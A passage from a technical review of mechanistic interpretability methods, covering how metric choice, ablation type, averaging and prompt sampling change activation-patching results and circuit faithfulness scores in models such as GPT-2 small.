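(P patched − P corrupted) / P corrupted,

where P is the probability of the correct answer. Say the correct answer has a probability of 0.001 in the corrupted run, one layer raises it to 0.01 and another to 0.05. The layers score 9 and 49 on this term, although they differ by only 0.04 in probability. Had the answer started at 0.1, the same two gains would have scored 0.09 and 0.49. Zhang and Nanda reproduced an extremely sharp peak with this score in GPT-J and traced it to the tiny denominator, which swapped numbers produce and noise mostly does not.

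### A patch that moves the logits but seldom the answer

A patch can overwrite an activation along a single direction and leave the rest unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used such patches on IOI to look for the direction GPT-2 small uses to represent whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, aiming to make the model choose the wrong name, and reported two scores for every patch.

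The first metric is the fractional decrease in logit difference (LD), 1 − (patched LD / original LD). It is 0 per cent if the patch does nothing and 100 per cent if the two names have equal logits after the patch. The second metric is interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name.

| Patched activation | Decrease in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
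|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| – its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| – its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| – its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| – its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Gradient direction in the residual stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |
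| – its connected part | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| – its disconnected part | 2.2% | 0.0% |

An optimiser found the MLP and residual-stream directions by searching for the patch that best changed the model's preference between the names. The gradient direction is the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. The disconnected part of a direction is the part that has no effect on the next step of the computation. For the MLP layer, this definition holds exactly, because the output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768 and so maps at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues used the part that the name movers do not read.

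The two scores give opposite impressions of the MLP direction, which removes almost half of the logit difference but changes the answer in only one case in 24. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit-difference score because several components of a circuit often contribute to the same signal. A component that reliably removes half of the logit difference is important even if it cannot change the answer alone, and three such components together would change it.

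That is a good argument for graded scores in general, but the model does not use the MLP direction. Patching the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Removing the disconnected part, which has no effect on the output by itself, cut the MLP direction's effect from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent, but cut the residual-stream direction's effect only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.

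A toy network from the paper shows how a part with no effect can matter. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. The first value varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second can affect the output but is zero unless patched. If the input is 1 and we patch in the value from an input of 5, along the direction that mixes the first and second hidden values equally, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output we would expect if the network stored x along that direction, but it actually passes x through the third value, which the patch did not change.

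So the fractional decrease made an artefact look like half of a mechanism. A researcher who looked only at interchange accuracy would have dismissed it, but partly by luck. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions of the same deceptive type that did change the answer, for example from "Paris" to "Rome", so a yes-or-no score would have been misleading there too. In both tasks, extra control patches of the whole layer and of the connected part revealed the problem.

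Makelov and colleagues read a decrease above 100 per cent as a sign that the patch changes the answer more often than not. Patching the gradient direction gave an average decrease of 111.5 per cent but changed the answer in only 45.1 per cent of cases. A minority of prompts with very large decreases could explain this, but the average alone would not show them.

### Searching for a whole circuit

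ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a score to build a circuit rather than to rate one patch at a time. The algorithm starts with every connection in the model and works back from the output, replacing each connection's activation with the value from a corrupted prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model's output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

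Conmy and colleagues also ran the search with the usual score for each task (logit difference for IOI and Python documentation, probability difference for the later-years task). They did the same with two rival methods, one that ranks components by gradients and one that learns which components to switch off. The table shows how well each version distinguished connections in circuits that researchers had already found by hand from all other connections, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

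| Task | ACDC, KL | ACDC, task score | Gradient ranking, KL | Gradient ranking, task score | Learned mask, KL | Learned mask, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Later year | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.805 | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.942 |

On two of the three tasks, whether ACDC worked at all depended on the choice of score. With the task score, it was barely better than chance on IOI and worse than chance on the later-years task. Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence based on this evidence. But the gradient ranking did slightly better with the task score on all three tasks, and the learned mask did slightly better with it on two. The large advantage of KL divergence therefore seems to come from the way ACDC searches, and it would be a mistake to assume it applies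 to every method.

When ACDC's goal is a high logit difference, it tends to discard heads that lower the logit difference, because removing them improves the score. On IOI, Conmy and colleagues found small circuits with logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model on their sentences. Asking ACDC to match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it causes another problem. In one run of an early version, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 as ACDC removed connections. ACDC removes a connection that raises the logit difference if the circuit's value is above the model's at that point, but keeps the same connection if the value is below it, so the final circuit depends on the order in which ACDC visits the connections.

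Using logit difference, Zhang and Nanda detected both negative name movers, while Conmy and colleagues found neither at any threshold. The results differ because Zhang and Nanda measured the signed effect of each head, so large negative effects stood out. Conmy and colleagues' search method, ACDC, tried to maximise logit difference, which favours deleting heads that lower it. With KL divergence and a low threshold, ACDC recovered both heads in a circuit of 443 out of 32,923 connections, along with many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

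The benchmark is limited because a circuit that a researcher assembled by hand is one account of the model and may be incomplete. For IOI, the comparison also used only 50 sentences, all from one template.

### Logits and probabilities in multiple choice

Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) needed both logits and probabilities to work out how models answer multiple-choice questions. Besides patching, they converted the model's state after each layer into scores over the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped there. In Olmo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer open model, the last layer raises the logits of all tokens, so it appears to strengthen the answer on a plot of logits, but it has no effect on the probabilities.

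It mattered more whether the metric was the correct letter's logit or the gap between that logit and the other letters' logits. At layer 29, the attention heads and the MLP layer both add a lot to the correct letter's logit. The MLP layer adds about as much to the other three letters' logits, so its effect on the gap is close to zero. The attention heads at layers 26, 27 and 29 create the gap. Ranking components by the correct letter's logit would therefore make the MLP layer look important for choosing the right letter, when it contributes by making the model answer with any of the four letters.

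But the logit difference between listed answers can miss what happens to other tokens in the vocabulary. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model first favoured A, B, C or D, which were not among the options. Olmo switched to the right set of letters only at layer 29. Before the switch, a logit difference between Q and Z would have compared two tokens that both ranked behind one of A, B, C or D.

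Even the point in training at which a model acquires a skill depends on the score. On a simple task with colours, the base version of Olmo went from near chance to near 100 per cent accuracy between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, where accuracy means ranking the correct letter above the other three. But the logit difference was still small at 100,000 and 200,000 steps, and it took much more training for the model to give the correct letter most of the probability.

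### Comparing scores before choosing one

More recent studies often justify their choice of score. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched four models for the circuit that determines whether a sentence should continue with a living agent or a thing. For example, "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a person, and "The victim was blinded by the" with something like a light. No single word is correct, so they used roughly 400 to 450 nouns of each kind and tried three scores: the average logit of the person nouns minus that of the inanimate nouns, the same difference using only the highest-scoring nouns of each kind, and the average difference in probability.

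Punzo and colleagues chose the first score, which used the complete sets and was stable across models. The probability scores fell in a narrow range because all probabilities add up to 1, so the average over 450 nouns can never exceed 1/450, or about 0.002. Punzo and colleagues compared how well the scores separated the two kinds of sentence, but not the circuits that each score would have produced. Their comparison therefore supports the choice but doesn't show whether it changed the result.

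The choice of score certainly affected which prompts Punzo and colleagues used. They kept a pair of sentences only if the score was positive for one and negative for the other, which removed 50 to 55 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model. Another score would have kept a different selection. Their score was an average over hundreds of nouns, so it gave "lawyer" as much weight as "captain" after "The ship was maneuvered by the". A pair could therefore be kept or removed because of words the model would never write there.

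*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) reports two scores for its patches. The researchers told small chat models to answer as, for example, "a good student" or "a bad student", and kept the multiple-choice questions that the first persona got right and the second got wrong. They then patched activations from the first persona's run into the second's. The graded score is the change in the correct option's logit relative to the average logit of all four options. The other is the share of questions on which the correct option ranks first.

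The study draws its main conclusions from the graded score, on which the first few MLP layers and the attention layers around the middle of the model had the largest effects. It plots the yes-or-no score in an appendix and does not say whether the two scores would rank the layers differently. The choice of score had to matter for individual heads, though. The study found eight heads with a strong helpful effect and four with a strong harmful one. The second persona gets every selected question wrong, so the share of correct answers is zero before any patch and no harmful head can lower it. On the yes-or-no score, all four harmful heads would have shown zero effect, the same as a head that does nothing. The same problem hid head 11.10, though less completely.

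### How far the case for logit difference goes

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference and advise against probability, mainly because probability can miss the harmful heads. The evidence supports them when researchers measure one component at a time and use a corrupted prompt that supplies a natural rival answer. In their IOI experiments, logit difference was the only score that picked out both harmful heads under every corruption they tried, and it never marked a helpful head as harmful.

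The recommendation is weaker outside those conditions. Logit difference is attractive because it can reveal harmful heads, but a search that rewards a high logit difference will discard them, so KL divergence is the better choice for ACDC. When either side of the comparison contains many tokens, the result depends on how the researcher combines them. If the model might produce a token outside the chosen pair, the researcher also needs to look at the probabilities.

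The objection to probability also depends on the direction of the patch. Zhang and Nanda only patched clean activations into corrupted runs, where the probability of the correct answer starts near zero. Noising, which patches corrupted activations into a clean run, would start from a probability of 0.48 on the same IOI prompts. From there, the probability has about as much room to rise as to fall, and it is close to its most sensitive to changes in the logits. Removing a harmful head's influence could then clearly increase it. Zhang and Nanda leave comparing the two directions to future work, and their models had at most 6 billion parameters.

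## How much does a circuit's faithfulness depend on the way it is calculated?

Changing the score can change which components end up in a circuit, and the finished circuit's faithfulness also depends on how researchers calculate it. Wang and colleagues reported 87 per cent faithfulness for their IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in other ways that seemed just as reasonable, and some results were above 100 per cent or below 0.

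### What counts as 0 and what counts as 100 per cent

Wang and colleagues divided one logit difference by another:

LD(C) / LD(G) × 100,

where LD(C) is the mean logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated, and LD(G) is the full model's. Miller and colleagues call this the logit difference recovered. At 0 per cent the circuit gives the two names equal logits, below 0 it favours the wrong name, and above 100 it favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

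Many later papers instead use the normalised version, f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)), which subtracts a baseline from both scores. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses the model's score on the corrupted prompt as the baseline, to compare tasks whose scores have different ranges. If the replacement values come from that same corrupted prompt, this baseline is also the model's score with every connection ablated.

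The baseline can change the score a lot. A circuit with no preference between the names scores 0 per cent by the plain ratio, but about 50 per cent by the normalised formula if the corrupted prompt swaps the two names. A patch that only does damage can seem to restore half of a behaviour for the same reason. If the corrupted prompt replaces the repeated name with a third one, as Hanna and colleagues did for IOI, the baseline is close to 0 and the two formulas roughly agree.

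Either formula can give values below 0 or above 1. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports negative values unchanged because the sign shows that an intervention pushed the score below the baseline. It is less clear whether a value above 1 is good. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that some researchers want the components that help with a task, while others want every component that affects it, including the harmful ones. They therefore split faithfulness into two scores, both calculated from a curve of f against circuit size. One is the area under the curve, where higher is better, and the other is the area between the curve and 1, where 0 is best.

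The two scores can reward very different circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists results for EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input. On IOI in Gemma-2, its area under the curve is 3.20 and its distance from 1 is only 0.04. The same circuits could not have produced both numbers, because circuits with an average faithfulness of 3.2 must be, on average, at least 2.2 away from 1. Hanna and colleagues describe the likely cause. Keeping the connections with the highest signed scores gives a circuit that performs better, but it leaves out the connections that work against the right answer.

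### Six choices behind one percentage

Miller and colleagues identified six decisions that go into an ablation test. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six the same way.

| Decision | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Layers, heads and MLP layers, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Whole components (nodes), single connections (edges), whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
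| What to put in its place | Zero, noise, an average, a value from another prompt | An average |
| Where in the sentence | Every token position, or positions that the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Remove clean activations, or restore them in a corrupted run | Remove |
| Which part of the model | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. That test lets each head in the circuit send its output to every later head in the circuit, even those it isn't connected to in their diagram. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections instead, the faithfulness scores rose substantially. When they also respected token positions, the median score was well over 100 per cent. They find this concerning because this version of the test is the closest to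 the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed.

Using values from a single other prompt (resampling) instead of averages lowered the faithfulness scores. The drop was statistically clear for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges. Tests that did not distinguish between token positions also gave consistently lower scores than tests that did.

The score also depends on the prompts used to calculate the replacement values. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven three-name sentences per template. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's score rose steadily as they averaged over more of these sentences. This may be because an average over a few sentences still carries traces of the particular names in them, which a larger sample would reduce. The score was also consistently higher for BABA prompts, in which the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave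 a drink to"), than for ABBA prompts, in which the correct name comes first. The published figure therefore depends on how many prompts of each order were in the test.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two other published circuits. On the Python documentation task, testing connections with averages gave much better results than testing them with resampled values. Respecting the token positions lowered the scores on this task, although it had raised them on IOI. This suggests that much of the circuit's computation happens at positions its discoverers had left out.

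The other circuit helps Pythia-2.8b recall whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When all the model's activations were replaced with averages, accuracy was roughly 33 per cent, the same as guessing. When they were resampled from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, accuracy was 0 per cent, because the new activations supply a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0 per cent when everything outside it was resampled. Miller and colleagues do not count this as a refutation, because the original researchers wanted to find where the model recalls the fact rather than identify a full circuit.

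### Why there is no correct circuit until the ablation is fixed

Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that if researchers specify a circuit by its connections, they should test it by ablating connections, and if they specify token positions, they should treat those positions separately in the test. They do not think any one value is generally correct for replacing ablated activations, and they use toy models to show why.

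The models come from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer without any training, so we know exactly what each model computes. One of the programs outputs, at each position in a sequence, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. In the compiled model, a connection runs directly from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the head uses only the position of each character from that connection.

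Whether this connection belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation:

1. Under resampling, the researcher replaces the connection's value with its value from another sequence. The characters differ, but the third position is still the third position, so the head receives the same position information as before. The output doesn't change, and the connection looks unnecessary.
2. Under zero ablation, the researcher replaces the value with zeros. The position information disappears, the output is wrong, and the connection looks essential.

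Both results are correct, but they measure different things, because resampling treats knowledge of positions as given and zero ablation counts it as part of the task. The prompts and the program alone do not determine which result to prefer.

Conmy and colleagues had tested their search algorithm, ACDC, and two rival methods on this model and another compiled one, and none of the three fully recovered the correct circuit. But they had defined the correct circuit as the connections needed under zero ablation, while all three methods used or approximated resampling. Miller and colleagues redefined it as the connections needed under resampling, and changed the two rivals to score connections instead of whole components. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly. ACDC already ablated connections, so it needed only the new definition.

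The same mismatch may affect ACDC's results on IOI, where the benchmark was a circuit that Wang and colleagues had tested with mean ablation. Some of the disagreement between the two circuits could therefore come from the difference in ablation methods, so a low AUROC does not necessarily mean that the search failed.

On IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for a circuit that only chooses between the names. The second recommendation applies only when the mean is taken over sentences that all call for a name. A mean over ordinary web text would also remove most of the cue for a name, so a description of a mean ablation test is incomplete without the dataset used for the mean. Mueller and colleagues likewise say that the replacement prompt largely defines the task. If it contains a random name, for example,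 the circuit's task is to choose the right name over a random one.

By this argument, part of the instability is legitimate, because a circuit can do well at one task and badly at another. But this doesn't justify all of it. Researchers have little reason to care how a circuit performs when its replacement values are averaged over exactly seven sentences. If the score rises as more sentences are averaged, the seven-sentence score is an imprecise estimate of the score a large sample would give.

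### The same choice in recent work

Researchers still disagree about what should replace an ablated activation, and the choice still has large effects. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) calculated normalised faithfulness for several circuits using three kinds of replacement: averages, resampled values, and learned constants, which an optimiser chooses to keep the output as close as possible to the full model's.

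| Task | Circuit | Averages | Resampled values | Learned constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Found by hand (26 heads) | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI | ACDC (402 edges) | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| IOI | EAP-IG (6,498 edges) | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| IOI | Edge Pruning (about 260 edges) | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Python documentation | Found by hand (8 heads) | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Python documentation | ACDC (129 edges) | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
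| Python documentation | EAP-IG (500 edges) | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

Of the four IOI circuits, the one found by Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to switch off, has the faithfulness score furthest from 1 with averages and closest to 1 with resampled values. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues chose the Edge Pruning and EAP-IG circuits for scoring at least 0.85 under resampling. The table also shows that no simple correction converts scores from one kind of ablation to another. All four IOI circuits score higher with averages than with resampled values, but on the Python task the two circuits found by software score lower with averages.

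A change in the absolute faithfulness score would matter less if better circuits still scored higher than worse ones. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on pairs of equal-sized circuits, made by swapping some components of a known circuit for others. They counted a circuit as better if it gave the model's own answer (or, for the later-year task, a valid year) on more held-out prompts. They checked how often faithfulness, measured by KL divergence, favoured the worse circuit.

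| Pairs compared | Resampled values | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year, two altered circuits | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| IOI, two altered circuits | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| IOI, published circuit and an altered one | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |

When faithfulness was calculated with zeros on the later-year task, it picked the better of two circuits no more often than chance. When it picked the worse circuit, that circuit gave a valid year about 26 percentage points less often than the better one. On IOI, averages were a worse choice than zeros. The comparison somewhat favours resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used resampled values to decide which circuit was better. Faithfulness calculated with resampling still picked the worse circuit in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs when the circuits were found by four automatic search methods.

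A circuit also tends to score best when researchers test it with the kind of ablation they used to find it. When Mueller and colleagues tested IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with values from a matched prompt, edge attribution patching came within 0.03 of perfect faithfulness if the search had also used matched prompts, but only within 0.29 if it had used averages. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit so that they could check the connections directly. In that model, the search with matched prompts no longer did better, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.78 for the search with averages. This suggests that matching the two ablations improves the faithfulness score without necessarily finding a more accurate circuit.

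Some methods are much less sensitive to the choice of replacement values. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads to find the backups that take over when the IOI circuit's main heads are missing. Its AUROC stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros, averages, resampled values or random noise. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time gave an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.75. Other researchers now routinely check for this sensitivity. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), for example, measures how much its effects change with the replacement values and cites Miller and colleagues as the reason.

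### Two ways to average

After choosing the ablation, a researcher still has to combine many prompts into one number. Take two prompts on which the circuit and the full model have these logit differences:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full model | 4 | 0.1 | 2.05 |
| Circuit as a share of full model | 25% | 1,000% | 512.5% |

The ratio of means divides the circuit's mean, 1, by the model's mean, 2.05, so the circuit seems to recover 49 per cent of the behaviour. The mean of ratios calculates a percentage for each prompt and averages them, so the same circuit seems to recover 512.5 per cent.

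The two are closely related. The ratio of means is itself an average of the single-prompt percentages, weighted by the full model's logit difference on each prompt:

ratio of means = Σ wᵢ rᵢ, with wᵢ = LDᵢ(G) / Σ LDⱼ(G),

where rᵢ is the percentage for prompt i. In the example, prompt 1 has a weight of 4 / 4.1, or 98 per cent, and prompt 2 has a weight of only 2 per cent. The mean of ratios weights them equally.

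Wang and colleagues calculated the IOI circuit's faithfulness score of 87 per cent as a ratio of means. When Miller and colleagues used the mean of ratios instead, the score was substantially higher. The ratio of means remains in use, for example in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which combines it with mean ablation.

Miller and colleagues also found several single-prompt percentages in the tens of thousands. Such values can occur when the denominator, the full model's logit difference, is very small. If it is 0.005 and the circuit's logit difference is 1, the circuit recovers 20,000 per cent. Even the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so the spread was not limited to a few outliers.

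Miller and colleagues consider a circuit a flawed explanation if its faithfulness varies widely between prompts, which an average can hide. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on each of two prompts, while the circuit has 7 on one and 0 on the other. Averaging the two per-prompt percentages gives a faithfulness of 100 per cent, and so does dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's, although the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Miller and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

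### Are the extreme scores harmless?

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reply that the variation between prompts is largely benign. They measure unfaithfulness, the distance of normalised faithfulness from 1:

U = |1 − Q(C) / Q(G)|,

where Q is the change in the score when the input goes from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, for the circuit C or the full model G. A perfect circuit has an unfaithfulness of 0.

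Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt and still got some bad scores. This rules out, as the main cause, using a single circuit for many prompts when it may suit some better than others. In their main example, GPT-2 small chooses a plural verb after phrases such as "The books from the shops". The circuits had about 826 connections, and the score was probability difference. Most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached 20.

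For that prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections and rose to around 80 when Wu and colleagues allowed more. They explain that a small, incomplete circuit can match the model on a single input by coincidence, and that adding connections can undo this match even as the circuit becomes more like the model in general. To reduce this noise, they gave each circuit the highest unfaithfulness found at its size or any larger one.

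They then compared prompts using rank correlations, which measure whether two quantities tend to rise together. Prompts with a small Q(G) tended to have higher unfaithfulness but a smaller undivided gap between the circuit's score and the model's. So the prompts with the largest ratios were generally not the ones on which the circuit's output was furthest from the model's. The ratios were large mainly because Wu and colleagues had divided by a number close to zero.

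This still leaves the question of why the gap doesn't shrink in proportion to Q(G), which would keep the ratio constant. Wu and colleagues' answer is a pattern they call selective contribution scaling. When a prompt has a stronger effect on the model, the contributions of the most important connections grow a lot and those of the minor ones barely change. An invented example with 23 connections shows the consequence for a circuit that keeps the top three:

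| | Strong prompt | Weak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of the top three connections | 3, 2 and 1 | 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Contributions of the other twenty | 0.05 each | 0.04 each |
| Effect in the full model | 7 | 1.4 |
| Effect in the circuit | 6 | 0.6 |
| Gap | 1 | 0.8 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.14 | 0.57 |

The gap is smaller on the weak prompt, yet unfaithfulness is four times as high. Wu and colleagues explained this with three correlations in real models. A smaller Q(G) went with contributions spread more evenly over many connections, a more even spread went with a circuit of fixed size capturing a smaller share of them, and a smaller share went with higher unfaithfulness.

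In the invented example every contribution is positive, so unfaithfulness cannot exceed 1. Scores of 20 or 80 most likely arise when contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel in the full model. If one connection adds 1 and another subtracts 0.99, the full effect is 0.01, and a circuit with only the first connection has an unfaithfulness of 99. The small denominator inflates that score, but the circuit still omits a connection almost as strong as the one it keeps.

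Wu and colleagues checked the correlations on subject-verb agreement, IOI and the later-year task, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, over a range of circuit sizes. The trends mostly held, although many individual correlations were not statistically significant. The finding about gaps did not hold on the later-year task, where the gaps first grew with Q(G) and then shrank. For that check, they left out the prompts in the top 30 per cent of the range.

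They conclude from this that researchers should use the ratio of means. Search methods add up each connection's scores over all prompts, so judging the circuit on its summed behaviour is consistent with how it was found. The ratio of means also gives little weight to prompts on which the model's own effect is small, where they think a poor score is the least informative about the circuit.

### What the reply leaves open

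The reply convincingly explains the percentages in the tens of thousands and most of the difference between the two averages. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the test on Wang and colleagues' circuit, but dividing by a small number has the same effect there. The reply explains the 50-point spread in the middle half of the prompts less clearly, because it is mainly about extreme scores.

It does not change the effects of ablating nodes rather than edges, of using averages rather than resampled values, or of token positions. Name order and the number of sentences averaged also still matter, since Miller and colleagues found both effects with both the ratio of means and the mean of ratios. Wu and colleagues themselves regard differences between templates as a serious problem. The argument from the compiled models is also unaffected, because it concerns which connections a circuit needs and involves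 no averaging over prompts.

Giving low weight to prompts on which the model barely prefers one answer also has a drawback, because many of the model's mistakes may be among them. Zhang and colleagues looked at the rare IOI prompts on which GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name. With averages as replacement values, the hand-made circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956, but it gave the model's wrong answer on only 15.2 per cent of these prompts. Small margins do not fully explain this, because the IOI circuits reproduced the model's correct answers more often than its mistakes even when the margins were equally small.

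They then searched for missing parts and added 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the model made 225 mistakes. The enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of them, up from 14.2 per cent for the original, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit's poor match on the prompts the model got wrong was a real defect that a ratio of means would barely have shown.

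## How much do results move when the same kind of prompts is drawn again?

If a researcher keeps the model, task, score and type of ablation the same but reruns the experiment on new prompts of the same kind, every average will come out slightly different. A circuit can change much more, because it is a list of the highest-scoring connections, and two connections with nearly equal scores can swap places when the averages shift a little.

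### What a handful of prompts can establish

The standard error of a sample's average estimates how far that average typically lies from the average over all prompts of the same kind. It equals s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores on single prompts and n is the number of prompts. In the earlier example with five prompts, the changes in logit difference were −0.3, −0.4, −0.3, −0.5 and 6.0, which have a standard deviation of 2.9. The mean change of 0.9 therefore has a standard error of 2.9/√5, or 1.3. Because the mean change is smaller than its standard error, it could easily have the opposite sign on five new prompts. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

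For a win rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the right answer wins on 16 prompts out of 20, that is 9 percentage points, and the usual range of 1.96 standard errors either side runs from 62 to 98 per cent. This simple range is unreliable for small samples. After 20 wins out of 20 its width is zero, as if 20 prompts had proved that the model never fails. The Wilson interval corrects this:

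(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent.

For 16 wins in 20 prompts, the 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval for the true win rate is about 58 to 92 per cent, so the true rate could be not much better than a coin toss or close to perfect. The interval is 84 to 100 per cent for 20 wins in 20, and 76 to 83 per cent for 400 wins in 500.

The sign test counts only the direction of each change, not its size. If an intervention had no consistent effect, the result on each prompt would be equally likely to go up or down. With five prompts, the probability that all five results go up is 1/32, and the probability that all five go down is also 1/32, so five changes in the same direction give a two-sided p-value of 0.0625. This is the lowest p-value possible with five prompts, so the test can't reach the conventional threshold of 0.05 however large the effect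 is. Six changes in the same direction give 0.031. In the example above, four results went down and one went up, which gives a p-value of 0.375.

Researchers can use the bootstrap when there is no convenient formula for how much a result would vary, either because it is a ratio of averages, like faithfulness, or because it isn't a number, like a circuit. They draw n prompts with replacement from a dataset of n prompts, so some appear more than once and about 37 per cent don't appear. They repeat the analysis on many such samples and look at how much the result varies.

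Rai and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how much a fixed circuit's faithfulness varies. They drew two samples from a test set of 200 prompts, calculated the circuit's faithfulness on each, and repeated this 2,000 times. For a typical test set, the two values differed by at most 5.6 percentage points in 95 per cent of the draws, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2 points. If two circuits score 82 and 86 per cent on separate sets of 200 prompts, the difference could therefore be due to the prompts alone.

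All these calculations treat the prompts as independent. Prompts built from the same template are not, so the real uncertainty is usually larger.

### How small changes in scores become different circuits

Edge attribution patching (EAP), the gradient shortcut described earlier, estimates the effect of ablating a connection from its clean value a and its corrupted value a′:

EAP = (a′ − a) × slope at the clean prompt,

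where the slope is the rate at which the loss (the task score with its sign reversed) changes with the input of the receiving component. Activations are lists of numbers, so the method multiplies entry by entry and adds up the results.

This is a straight-line estimate, and it fails if the curve happens to be flat at the clean prompt. Hanna and colleagues therefore introduced EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients:

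EAP-IG = (a′ − a) × average slope between the corrupted and the clean prompt.

Averaging over five blends of the two inputs also made KL divergence usable as a score. At the clean prompt, the output hasn't moved away from the original, so the slope of the divergence is zero and plain EAP gives every connection a score of zero.

Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a connection's score varies from prompt to prompt. On the later-year task, the exact effects of ablating connections had a standard deviation of about half their mean, while the gradient estimates had one larger than their mean. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP scores also varied more relative to their mean than exact ablation effects did. Some of the variation is therefore real, because a connection matters more on some prompts than on others, but the gradient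 estimates add further variation.

Even when the spread across prompts is as large as the mean, averaging over 1,000 prompts reduces the error to about 3 per cent of the mean. Ranking connections with similar average effects can still be unreliable. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 0.020 and 0.019, and their scores vary independently. The table shows how often the weaker one would rank higher.

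| Standard deviation across prompts | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (half the mean) | 24% | 1% |
| 0.02 (about equal to the mean) | 36% | 13% |

If two connections have nearly equal scores and the cut-off for the circuit falls between them, which one is included depends on which prompts were drawn. A model with tens of thousands of connections has many such near ties around any cut-off.

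### A hundred bootstrap samples

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They also ran EAP-IG on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index for each combination, with the circuit error in brackets. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions.

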